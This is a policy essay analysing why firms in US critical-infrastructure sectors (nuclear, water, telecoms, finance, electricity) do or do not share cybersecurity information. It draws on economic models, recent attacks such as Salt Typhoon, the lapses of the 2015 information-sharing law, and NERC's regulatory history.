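Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument because the grades remain secret. A review the industry commissioned in 1985 recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the utilities rejected the idea. INPO replies that staff would stop speaking frankly if their words could end up in newspapers or in court.

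### Drinking water: similar work, tens of thousands of operators

Drinking water is far more fragmented than nuclear power. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. Many have only a handful of staff and no one who works on computer security. The largest system, New York City's, supplies less than 3 percent of the country's population, so no single utility gets a large enough share of the benefits to justify paying for the others.

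The membership of WaterISAC, the sector's ISAC, is what Olson would have expected. Only a few hundred utilities, about one in a hundred community systems, have joined as paying members. Larger utilities are much more likely to belong, so the members serve far more than 1% of the population. Still, most operators contribute nothing to the sector's main body for exchanging warnings.

Recent attacks have mostly exploited basic weaknesses. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and displayed a political message on its screen. They had looked for one make of internet-connected controller, often still using the manufacturer's default password, and found it at other US water utilities too. In January 2024 a water tank overflowed in the small town of Muleshoe, Texas, after hackers with apparent links to Russia got into its controls.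 Neither attack interrupted the supply of drinking water.

The Aliquippa attack shows the value and limits of similarity between utilities. Because many utilities used the same controller, one victim's experience was directly useful to the others, and exact instructions could fit in a short warning. But the warning could not help operators who never received it or had nobody to change the password.

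Federal officials had already tried to go beyond voluntary action. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their periodic inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and would burden small towns with costs, and two national water associations joined them. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October, about six weeks before the attack on Aliquippa.

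The agency could still enforce an older law that requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write emergency plans. In May 2024 it said that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of that law. Inspectors may have concentrated on the worst systems, so the figure does not describe the whole sector, but it contrasts with the praise that official reviewers gave the water partnership in 2007 and 2008. Those reviewers were judging how well the sector's leaders planned and worked with government. A few dozen capable people from large utilities and associations can do that well while thousands of small systems leave their default passwords unchanged.

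### Telecommunications: few carriers and a long partnership

Having few large firms has not been enough to make US telecommunications one of the safest sectors. Three companies, AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, run the national mobile networks, and a few others own most of the cable and long-distance fibre, although there are also hundreds of small rural carriers. The large carriers have worked with government for decades. In 1984 they and federal officials set up the National Coordinating Center, where company and government staff worked together to restore service in emergencies. In 2000 the center also became the sector's ISAC.

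None of this kept out Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese state. It broke into at least nine US telecommunications and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen (Gallagher 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). It also targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump when he was running for president. When the intrusions became public in autumn 2024, the hackers had been working their way through almost all the major US carriers for several years, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*.

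The way the hackers got in suggests that the carriers could have done more to stop them, though a powerful intelligence agency might have got into some of these networks anyway. In August 2025 the United States and allied governments reported in an advisory on the campaign that the hackers had had considerable success with publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that investigators had seen no use of previously unknown ones. Carriers could have fixed the known flaws by acting on public information, without a secret tip from a competitor.

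The government also withheld a warning of its own. Gallagher revealed that in June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA had found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecommunications networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, despite pressure from Congress. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the hacks. That claim is probably too strong, at least for one weakness in the report, which was in SS7, an old system that carriers use to route calls between networks. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance but not to break in.

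The old partnership's purpose may explain part of the failure. Officials and carriers had built it to keep phones working, and Salt Typhoon also wanted the phones working so that it could listen in. A sector can be very good at restoring service together and still have little practice at finding intruders who don't disrupt it.

Having few firms is not enough if most of the harm falls on people outside the sector. In the earlier arithmetic, firms in the sector received the whole benefit of 60. But when spies read a politician's messages, most of the damage falls on the politician and the country, not the carrier. If the carriers together receive only 20 of the 60, each of four equal carriers gains 5 from a measure that costs 10, so none of them pays for it.

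The nuclear and telecommunications industries differed more in how much of the harm from a failure fell on the firms themselves than in how many firms they had. An accident at one nuclear plant threatened every owner's business, so much of the harm fell on the firms that could prevent it. After Salt Typhoon, telecommunications customers had few other carriers to turn to, because the hackers had breached most of the alternatives too.

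The carriers eventually responded in May 2026, when eight companies formed a non-profit, the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (C2 ISAC). AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) lists the founders as AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. Only private companies can take part, and the founders' security chiefs make up the board, which AT&T's security chief chairs, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. Inside Towers' *U.S. Telecom Firms Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* reported that the founders want to share more information than they could in groups tied to government.

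C2 ISAC fits Olson's argument better than the sector's earlier history does, since a few large firms are paying for something that may benefit the rest. The timing fits less well, because the sector had had only a few large carriers for many years, but they set up their own body only after a severe attack had hit most of them. It is too early to know whether they will tell each other about intrusions sooner than before.

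Public policy has moved back towards voluntary action. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks against intruders, but reversed itself that November. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill for voluntary best practices with optional independent certification. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) presented the bill as following that reversal.

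A partnership of carriers cannot fix some of the remaining exposure. A House investigation found in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications firms still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States despite years of federal restrictions. One of their networks had appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*).

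### Finance and electricity: many firms around a large core

Reviewers have rated the finance and electricity partnerships among the strongest, and both sectors have many firms. The United States has more than 4,000 insured banks and a similar number of credit unions, not counting insurers, brokers and investment funds. It also has about 3,000 electric utilities, most of them owned by towns or by their customers.

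Banking and electricity both have a core of very large companies. The four biggest banks hold about 40 percent of US bank assets, and JPMorgan Chase alone holds around 15 percent. In electricity, about 170 investor-owned utilities serve about 70 percent of customers. This resembles Olson's third case, in which a sector has many members but at least one gains enough to pay for everyone.

"Few firms" therefore bundles together several traits that do not always go together. The table separates them for the sectors in this section.

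| Sector | Number of firms | Weight of the largest | Similarity of operations | Means of the smaller firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 22 INPO members | Nearly all are large | High | Good |
| Telecommunications | Hundreds | Three national mobile networks | Medium: mobile, cable and fibre | Often poor |
| Electricity | About 3,000 | About 170 serve seven in ten customers | High | Mixed |
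| Finance | More than 8,000 banks and credit unions, plus others | Four hold two fifths of bank assets | Medium: banks, insurers and funds | Often poor |
| Drinking water | About 50,000 | Largest serves under 3 percent of people | High | Very poor |

The number of firms on its own explains little about whether a partnership works. Finance has hundreds of times as many firms as nuclear power, yet reviewers admire its partnership. Meanwhile, a few large telecom carriers failed to keep spies out of their networks.

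Concentration better explains who starts a partnership than whether it works. Large banks and utilities can pay for analysts, and they gain enough from a safer sector to justify part of the cost. Water has no company that large, which helps explain why its ISAC reaches so few operators. But having large firms doesn't guarantee an effective partnership, as the concentrated telecommunications sector shows.

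Companies get more use out of each other's warnings when they are similar. Electricity companies therefore benefit more than a bank and an insurer would, though even those two may use the same email system and face the same criminals. The water sector is an example of how similarity cannot make up for a lack of staff. The electricity sector also has mandatory security rules for its most important equipment, so its record is not due only to its structure.

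Olson's worry that small members would exploit large ones hardly matters for warnings, because a large bank loses almost nothing when a small one reads its alert for free. But the small bank can use the alert only if it has someone with the time and skill to act on it. A sector's largest firms can pay for good warnings, but they have much less reason to pay for staff at thousands of smaller companies.

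## When do competing firms share security information?

Rival banks face the same criminals. Silberstein (2022), who then ran the finance sector's ISAC, told Congress that a highly competitive industry can work together on security because criminals try the same attack on as many victims as possible.

But commercial rivalry discourages sharing. If a breach drives customers from one bank to another, the second bank gains and has less reason to help prevent such breaches. The first bank also has good reason to keep quiet, because the other members of its ISAC are the firms best placed to take its customers. Whether firms share despite this rivalry depends partly on what kind of information they would have to give up.

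### What it costs to tell a competitor

Siboni and Klein, writing for an Israeli security institute, listed weaknesses, methods of attack, and the identity and motives of attackers among the information that firms in a sector can usefully share. Some of these are much easier for a firm to disclose than others.

Firms usually lose the least by sharing details of an outside attacker, such as the address of a hostile server, a copy of a malicious file or the wording of a fake email. A bank can pass these on without revealing whether the attack succeeded or telling rivals anything about its business.

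Information about a firm's own weaknesses and breaches is much riskier to share, because it can lead to lawsuits, questions from regulators and lost customers. If the firm has not yet fixed the flaw, a leak could also help the next attacker.

Some security knowledge is a commercial asset. An antivirus company makes money by recognising malicious files before its competitors do, so it gives up some of its advantage whenever it shares one. In January 2003 the security firm Next Generation Software Services complained that CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting software flaws, had passed the firm's findings to potential competitors. The firm then cut its ties with CERT.

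The same piece of information can be worth much more to one firm than to another. A bank collects malicious files as a by-product of defending itself, but for an antivirus company they are part of the product. A single report can also combine all three kinds of information, since it is hard to explain how an attacker got in without describing the weakness they used.

### Why firms might share nothing even if they don't compete

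Firms may withhold security information for reasons other than rivalry. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that gain nothing from each other's misfortunes and found that they could still end up sharing nothing.

In the model, each firm decides how much to spend on security. Spending makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If a firm shares information, part of its spending also protects its partner, at no extra cost to itself.

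In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of help from a partner improves a firm's security as much as a dollar of its own spending. If each firm would spend $10 alone, and each now shares half of what it learns, each spends $6.67 and gets help worth $3.33 from its partner, for a total of $10. Each firm is as secure as before but spends a third less.

In other cases sharing changes the level of security too. In one of their examples, a firm's chance of a breach is:

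1 ÷ ((x + 1) × (y + 1))

In this model, a firm that would lose 100 in a breach does best on its own to spend 9 on security, which leaves a 10 percent chance of a breach. If two such firms share three quarters of what they learn, each spends 4 and the chance falls to 5 percent. But Gordon and colleagues also built an example in which sharing leads a firm to cut its spending so much that a breach becomes slightly more likely. The firm is still better off, because it saves more on security than it adds in expected losses.

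So far the firms have had to share. If they can choose, one of the two firms that spend 6.67 each may stop sharing. The other firm then has to provide all of its own protection, so it goes back to spending 10. If it keeps sharing, the first firm still benefits from half of that spending, which is worth 5, and needs to spend only 5 itself instead of 6.67. The first firm gains by withholding its information, while the second gets nothing in return for sharing and has no reason to continue.

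Gordon and colleagues concluded that two firms would share nothing without an added incentive, although both would be better off if both shared. They cited a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC.

This result applies better to knowledge that a firm has to pay for, such as the results of testing a defence, than to a warning about an attacker, because a bank that receives a warning may not cut its security budget. The firms in the model also choose only once, whereas members of an ISAC deal with each other for years and can exclude anyone who does not share.

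Gordon and colleagues also suggested a remedy in which the sharing body charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully. Each firm would then care about its partners' breaches as much as its own. But the body would need to know a great deal about every member's defences and losses, which firms are already reluctant to reveal. The mutual insurer for US nuclear plants is fairly close to this arrangement, because every owner helps pay for the others' accidents.

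### Why close competitors might share more

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model (*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, 2005), firms share more security information when their products are closer substitutes. Most people would expect firms with very similar products to share the least, because customers can easily switch between them.

The model has two firms. Each first chooses how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then sets its price. Customers care about security, so these choices change the demand for each firm's product. The demand for one firm's product shifts by:

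own spending − k × rival's spending + d × rival's spending × share the rival discloses − cost of leaks

The first two terms mean that a firm gains customers when it spends on security and loses some when its rival does. The third means that a firm benefits when its rival shares information, because customers trust a firm more if they know it is learning from others. The last is the business a firm loses if its own disclosures leak.

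A firm that shares security information can benefit even when sharing strengthens demand for its rival's product. A rival with stronger demand has less need to cut prices to win customers, so it raises them. The first firm can then raise its own prices without losing as many customers. If the two products are very similar, price competition is fierce and both firms gain a lot from easing it.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version. Suppose a leak harms only the firm whose information escapes, and that the harm is c times the square of the share disclosed. The share that each firm chooses to disclose is then:

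similarity × d × spending ÷ (4 × c)

Similarity runs from 0, for unrelated products, to almost 1, for nearly identical ones. If d is 0.5, spending is 4 and c is 1, firms with a similarity of 0.2 disclose 10 percent of what they know, and firms with a similarity of 0.8 disclose 40 percent. Doubling the cost of leaks halves both figures. In the full model, firms whose products are closer substitutes also spend more on security, which increases sharing further.

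The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Sharing must help the rival attract customers.** This means that d has to be positive. If it is negative, the firms share nothing.
- **Security must not be mainly a way to take customers from the rival.** This means that k has to be fairly small.
- **Sharing must not make each sale much cheaper for the rival.** Otherwise the rival can cut its prices, and the firm that shared has made its own competition tougher.

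Gal-Or and Ghose use "more competitive" to mean that firms' products are more alike, not that the market has more firms. They noted that the gains from sharing rise as the number of firms falls, and found that larger firms share more because they can spread the benefits of security over more sales. Their model is therefore compatible with the view that small groups of large firms cooperate best.

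Sharing probably helps a rival attract customers in some industries but not others. It seems plausible for the security companies Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind, because corporate buyers may know which alliances a supplier belongs to. Few bank customers know whether their bank belongs to an ISAC, but if fewer breaches make people more willing to bank online, every bank gains. The effect of sharing depends on whether customers who hear about a breach move to a competitor or avoid that type of product altogether.

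Gal-Or and Ghose did not test their model against data on what firms share, so it is better evidence that rivalry need not prevent sharing than that rivalry encourages it. In the model, part of the firms' gain comes from charging customers more. Society still benefits overall, but only if the firms don't use their meetings to fix prices.

### How rival banks came to cooperate

Finance is the best-known example of competitors sharing security information, but Atkins and Lawson noted in 2021 that its record was poorly understood. Financial firms set up an ISAC in 1999 that let members report anonymously. It struggled at first to reach smaller institutions, and in December 2003 the Treasury agreed to buy $2 million of its services to help it improve and expand.

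A much more serious shared threat arrived in September 2012, when hackers began flooding the websites of large US banks with so much traffic that customers could not log in. A group calling itself the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters claimed responsibility and often named its next targets in advance. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The prosecutors said the campaign had started on a small scale in late 2011, lasted until mid-2013, and hit 46 financial institutions on at least 176 days. William Carter of CSIS called the campaign "a really significant moment" in WatersTechnology's *Nation States Targeting Banks as Cyber Threat Evolves*.

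It was unusually easy for rival banks to cooperate against these attacks. Anyone could see that a bank's website was down, so the bank had no secret to protect. The useful information was technical: which computers the traffic came from, what it looked like and which filters stopped it. The attackers also moved from bank to bank, so a bank that had just been hit could help the next targets. Customers of nearly every large bank had the same trouble, so no bank could gain much by appearing safer than its rivals.

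Banks found it harder to get information from the government, which kept much of what it knew about the attackers secret. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank officials one-day security clearances so it could brief them.

In 2016 eight of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, created a separate group called the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center. They wanted to work with each other and with the government on failures that could damage the whole financial system, such as a long interruption to payments between banks. In 2020 the group admitted large energy companies and became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk.

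In a group this small, a bank can discuss things it would hesitate to tell thousands of ISAC members, such as which of its systems the other banks depend on most. The eight banks also resemble each other more than they resemble a credit union. But smaller institutions may get less valuable information, since the firms with the most to contribute can now share some of it outside the ISAC.

Large multinational firms are harder to trust with national security information because their global interests can conflict with those of the US government. The government keeps a list of "Section 9" firms, named after a section of a 2013 presidential order, where a cyberattack could cause catastrophic damage. Carnegie Endowment's *The National Security Implications of Cyber Attacks Against the Financial Sector* argued that the financial firms on the list must work with the government as partners, but pointed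 out that many are multinational.

Atkins and Lawson found that "considerable gaps remain" even in this model sector. They thought the gaps revealed limits in the government's policy framework as well as shortcomings at particular firms. GAO's 2020 review, *Financial Services Cybersecurity*, found one such gap at the Treasury, the sector's lead agency, which was not tracking the sector's many security projects or ranking them against the sector's own goals. The government therefore couldn't say with much confidence which parts of the partnership were reducing risk.

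The financial sector's ISAC reported that sharing among its members rose by 60 percent between August 2020 and August 2021 (Enterprise Security Tech, *Supply Chain, Ransomware Threats Drove 60% Increase in Financial Firm Cyber Intel*, 2021). It attributed the increase to ransomware and attacks through suppliers, and said that sharing reached record peaks during large-scale threats. This supports the idea that a shared threat encourages sharing. But members also had more attacks to report that year, so they may have shared more without becoming more open about each attack.

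### A club that makes rivals contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a harder test than finance of whether competitors will share security information, because its members sell security and the information they share is part of their product. Competitors Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec formed the alliance in 2014. It became an independent non-profit in 2017 under Michael Daniel, formerly President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. By May 2018 it had sixteen member companies, according to Daniel's testimony to a Senate committee, *Defending Against Cyber Threats Challenges for the Financial Services Industry* (2018).

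Its central rule is that members must give information in order to receive it. At first, each company had to supply at least 1,000 malicious files a day that were not already in a widely used public database. That kept out companies that wanted only to receive, but it rewarded quantity, so a thousand files with no explanation could count for more than one that revealed a major campaign.

The alliance later adopted a points system. Members submit information to a shared platform in a standard format, and software scores each submission. A file or internet address earns more points if it comes with context, such as how the attackers used it and at what stage of the attack. Members must earn a minimum number of points to keep their access. They can see who submitted what, but not who the victims were.

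This removes most of the gain from keeping quiet that Gordon and colleagues described. The alliance also knows that a silent member has something to report, because a large security company finds new malicious files every day.

Under the rule, a company can still meet its quota with ordinary material and save its best discoveries for its own customers. Members have some reason to share better material, since they can compete on how well their products use information as well as on how much they have. A good reputation among other members' researchers may also benefit them.

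In 2015 the alliance's members published a joint study of CryptoWall, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment, and estimated the damage at $325 million. In May 2018 Cisco, another member, discovered that hackers had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices with malware called VPNFilter. It gave the other members its analysis before announcing the discovery, so they could prepare protection for their own customers. Cisco gave up some of its head start over its competitors, although it still got the public credit.

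The alliance has reason to publicise these examples, and they don't show how much harm it prevented overall. They do show that competitors can share commercially valuable information, at least when they all produce plenty of it and someone tracks what each contributes. The same rule would work badly in the water sector, where a small utility might go years without finding anything to report. An ISAC that excluded it for not reporting would lose one of the members that most needed its warnings.

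### What members say about sharing

In a study published in 2019, Alain Mermoud and colleagues surveyed 262 members of Switzerland's national ISAC. They treated sharing as a decision by individuals, because an ISAC learns about an incident only if someone at the firm bothers to report it. They asked about factors such as what members expected in return, how much effort sharing took and how much they trusted each other. They found significant links between members' answers and how much they said they shared.

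The survey covered only existing members and relied on their own accounts of their behaviour. It also can't easily separate cause from effect. Someone who trusts the other members may share more as a result, or may have come to trust them by sharing.

Szlęzak (2026) studied what drives Polish banks to cooperate on cybersecurity while competing for business, which management researchers call "coopetition". The expected benefits were mostly commercial: smaller financial losses, fewer regulatory fines and more trust from customers. The expected gain in trust fits Gal-Or and Ghose's assumption that cooperation can increase demand, but it is weaker evidence than an observed change in customer behavior. Szlęzak recommended that banks set up formal sharing systems instead of relying on informal contacts, and that regulation encourage this.

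### Lawyers, regulators and the 2015 Act

Even when a firm wants to share, its lawyers may advise against it. Sharing network data might expose customers' private information, and a breach report could later become evidence in a lawsuit. Center on Law and Security (2016), a report from New York University, pointed out that government is both a partner and an enforcer. A firm that asks one agency for help might find that another agency uses the same facts against it.

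Competitors also worry about antitrust law, although the legal risk of exchanging technical warnings has probably always been small. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But this was a policy statement and did not bar private lawsuits.

Congress offered firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", but separate from the agency CISA). According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes that sharing information also does not waive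 a company's legal privilege over it, and that the law limits the government's use of that information for regulatory enforcement.

The protections apply only if a company shares information for a cybersecurity purpose and removes personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. They do not cover fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging customer lists.

The Act reduces some drawbacks of disclosure much more than others. It works very well for sharing details of an outside attacker. It also covers software weaknesses, but it protects the sharing of information, not the conduct that allowed a breach. Customers can still sue a bank for careless security or take their business elsewhere. The Act also gives companies no reason to share knowledge they would rather sell.

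### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. The renewal ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). In September, a temporary spending bill moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

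The Act was therefore in force on 5 December 2026, with six days left. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November to renew it for ten years. The House put a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure on social media companies, which is a separate dispute.

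The lapses offered a rough test of how much legal protection matters. If fear of lawsuits had been the main barrier to sharing, sharing should have fallen sharply when the protection disappeared. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) repeated a former Defense Department adviser's prediction that it would "almost cease to exist overnight".

The available accounts suggest that sharing changed little when the legal protections lapsed. Halcyon, a company that fights ransomware, told MeriTalk during the first lapse that it would carry on as if the protections still applied, because it expected Congress to renew them. A former senior CISA official also expected no immediate disruption. A year after the first lapse began, Daniel, who still leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing.

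Nobody appears to have published figures that compare sharing before, during and after the lapses, so this evidence is a few informed opinions. It comes mainly from organisations strongly committed to sharing, which would probably be the last to stop. Both lapses were also short, and many firms expected Congress to restore the protection, so a permanent expiry could have a much larger effect.

The uncertainty may do more harm to firms that have not yet started sharing. Daniel thought it had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that repeated short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. A firm with an established programme can tolerate a gap of a few weeks, but one deciding whether to hire staff and sign agreements may wait.

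Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act unchanged for a medium term and use that time to update it for AI. He thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what companies will need to share, but would like the law to mention threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

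## Does regulation strengthen a voluntary partnership?

The 2015 Act makes it safer for companies to share information but doesn't require them to protect an. thing. Other security laws require protection and penalise companies that fall short. Reviewers have found some of the strongest partnerships in heavily regulated sectors such as finance and nuclear power. This is a little surprising, because a partnership depends on candour, and few companies are candid with a regulator that can fine them. The executives who advised the president in 2008, however, preferred voluntary action.

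### Why rules might help, and why they might backfire

Reviewers credited regulation with introducing companies to officials and with making stricter rules a believable threat. Regulation may also build expertise, because officials have to learn how an industry works to write and enforce security rules, and companies have to hire people who understand security to comply with them.

A rule can also keep companies from underbidding each other by skimping on security. Suppose two companies bid for a contract that costs $1 million to carry out, and good security costs another $100,000. If the customer buys on price and can't see the difference in security, the company that includes good security loses the contract. If both companies must meet the same standard, both have to include the cost of security in their bids.

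The main danger is that companies hide problems from anyone who can penalise them. Suppose a utility finds intruders in its network and realises that it had neglected a software fix the rules required. Help from the government and other utilities would be worth 20. If the utility reports the intrusion, there is a 30 percent chance that the regulator learns of the neglect and fines it 100, an expected fine of 30. If it keeps quiet, the chance is 5 percent and the expected fine is 5. On average, reporting leaves the utility 10 worse off and silence leaves it 5 worse off, so it keeps quiet.

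Officials can change this calculation by keeping reports away from the people who issue fines. If that lowers the chance of a fine after a report to 10 percent, reporting leaves the utility 10 better off. Alternatively, officials can make reporting compulsory and add a fine of 200 for concealment. Silence then costs 15 on average, more than the 10 that reporting costs. The US electricity industry uses both methods.

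### How electricity's voluntary rules became law

On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. Utilities responded by founding the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote rules for running the shared grid. Compliance was voluntary, but each utility had a strong selfish reason to want its neighbours to comply.

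This arrangement lasted until 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people lost power. An Ohio utility, FirstEnergy, had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines, and a software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room. American and Canadian investigators found several violations of NERC's voluntary rules, and their first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory and enforceable.

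The 2003 blackout is strong evidence that a shared threat and a long history of cooperation are not enough for a voluntary partnership to succeed. Electricity companies had both, along with an established organisation and detailed rules that they had largely written themselves, but nobody could make a careless utility cut the trees near its power lines.

Congress gave the rules legal force in 2005. NERC still drafts them with the industry, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them and can order NERC to write new ones. A set of security rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards became mandatory in 2008. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are now 14. They cover matters such as staff training, access to control systems, software fixes, incident response and suppliers.

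The security standards carried heavy penalties, but at first companies could avoid them because each decided which of its own assets were critical enough to be covered. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer complained that fewer than a third of companies that owned or ran power plants had identified even one critical asset. Later versions of the standards replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as the size of a plant.

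NERC added rules on physical security after gunmen damaged transformers at a California substation in 2013. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reported that NERC's audits had found no major failures to comply with these rules as of February 2018. But NERC keeps the detailed findings confidential, so outsiders cannot check this, as with the grades of nuclear plants.

### Learning by writing rules together

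Critics of arrangements like NERC's often worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Utilities know far more than the government about running a grid, so a regulator has to rely on the companies it is supposed to control.

Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg (2018), in *Beyond regulatory capture*, thought this framing was incomplete because it assumes that the necessary expertise already exists as a neutral body of knowledge, which a regulator either has or must borrow. They used the history of the grid's cybersecurity standards to argue that people create expertise during political argument, and that it reflects their values and working lives.

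Grid operators and computer security specialists approach grid security differently. A security specialist who learns of a software flaw wants to fix it at once, but a power plant operator may reasonably refuse because the fix could mean stopping equipment that has to run around the clock. Neither can write a sensible rule alone. Sahin and colleagues' review of earlier research describes regulators and industry writing the standards together, which helped to reduce the divide between the two professions, although tensions remain.

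This is the best evidence that regulation can build working relationships as well as frighten companies. It also suggests that the process of writing a rule may be useful even when the rule is mediocre. The 2003 blackout shows that voluntary efforts had failed to make everyone use what they knew, but the history of one industry can't show that a purely voluntary effort would have failed to build the same expertise.

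### An ISAC inside the enforcement body

NERC has run the electricity sector's ISAC, the E-ISAC, since 1999. The same organisation therefore checks whether utilities follow the rules and asks them to share their security problems in confidence.

NERC tries to solve this with a code of conduct for E-ISAC staff that keeps what members tell them away from enforcement. According to its guide (E-ISAC, 2026), the E-ISAC also removes information that would identify a member before sending a warning more widely, unless the member agrees otherwise.

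The E-ISAC's chief executive told Congress that it had more than 1,900 member and partner organisations, and that its members served over 85 percent of the electricity meters in North America (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*). Its reach is much wider than that of the water sector's ISAC.

The mandatory rules probably make the E-ISAC's work easier. Ball described them as a common foundation that timely warnings complement, because threats change faster than rules. A warning about a new attack is more useful to a utility that already keeps track of its equipment and has staff responsible for security. The comparison has limits, because the standards focus on the high-voltage grid and leave out much of the local network that brings power to homes.

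NERC also sends utilities alerts that recommend protections. Utilities can usually decide how to respond, but for some alerts NERC can require them to report their progress. Few partnerships have any such way to check whether members act on warnings.

### Monitoring without a confession

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) partly avoids the problem of reluctant reporting because devices at the edge of a participating utility's network collect data about its internet traffic. Analysts at a national laboratory compare the data with other information, including classified intelligence, and warn the utility if they find signs of an attacker.

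A utility that takes part makes one large decision to be open, instead of a new one each time something embarrassing happens. Its lawyers can argue over the terms once. The analysts may also find intruders that the utility didn't know about and so couldn't have reported.

The Department of Energy and the industry share the cost of CRISP, as Hill Heat's *Electric Grid, Pipeline, and LNG Facility Security, Resilience, and Emergency Response* (2026) notes. Ball said CRISP participants serve more than 90 percent of US electricity customers. Large companies serve most of those customers, so the figure doesn't show what share of utilities participate. Ball asked Congress for money to help smaller companies benefit. Utilities outside the programme can see some of its findings through the E-ISAC.

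CRISP's most impressive result concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that US officials believe was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. According to Ball, CRISP began reporting on the group to its members in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and the US government warned the public. Ball didn't say how many members used the reports to find or remove intruders.

Ball also told Congress that no cyberattack was known to have cut off electricity to customers in North America. This is encouraging, but an attacker who is waiting for a war has no reason to cause an outage before then.

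### Exercises

Every two years the E-ISAC runs GridEx, in which utilities and officials rehearse their response to attacks on the grid. Participation has gone up and down:

| Exercise | Participating organisations |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 |
| 2019 | More than 500 |
| 2023 | 252 |
| 2025 | More than 370 |

Security Magazine treated the growth up to 2019 as a sign that the industry understood the threat. But RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* described the 2023 figure as the second decline in a row and the lowest since 2013, although more individuals took part than in the previous exercise. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that participation rose by nearly 50 percent in the November 2025 exercise, partly because the organisers had added easier ways to take part.

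The mandatory standards stayed in force throughout, so they can't explain these swings. Regulation may keep a utility's basic security from slipping, but it doesn't guarantee steady enthusiasm for voluntary work. NERC did follow up on the 2025 exercise, publishing the lessons in March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

### Do utilities trust the wall?

Some utilities don't trust the separation between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff. In 2023, Utility Dive covered a report from a group that continued the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity. According to the report, company lawyers sometimes advised utilities to withhold information from the E-ISAC. The lawyers were worried about liability, potentially including enforcement action, because the E-ISAC is part of NERC, which FERC oversees. The report didn't show how often lawyers gave this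 advice.

Sahin and colleagues found similar fears when they interviewed 22 people who had audited, written or worked under the security standards. Eight said that distrust of the agencies made utilities slow to report incidents. One said that many utilities were afraid because they had seen few clear examples of what happens to reported information. Another thought that utilities would report more quickly if the agencies had people who could come and help.

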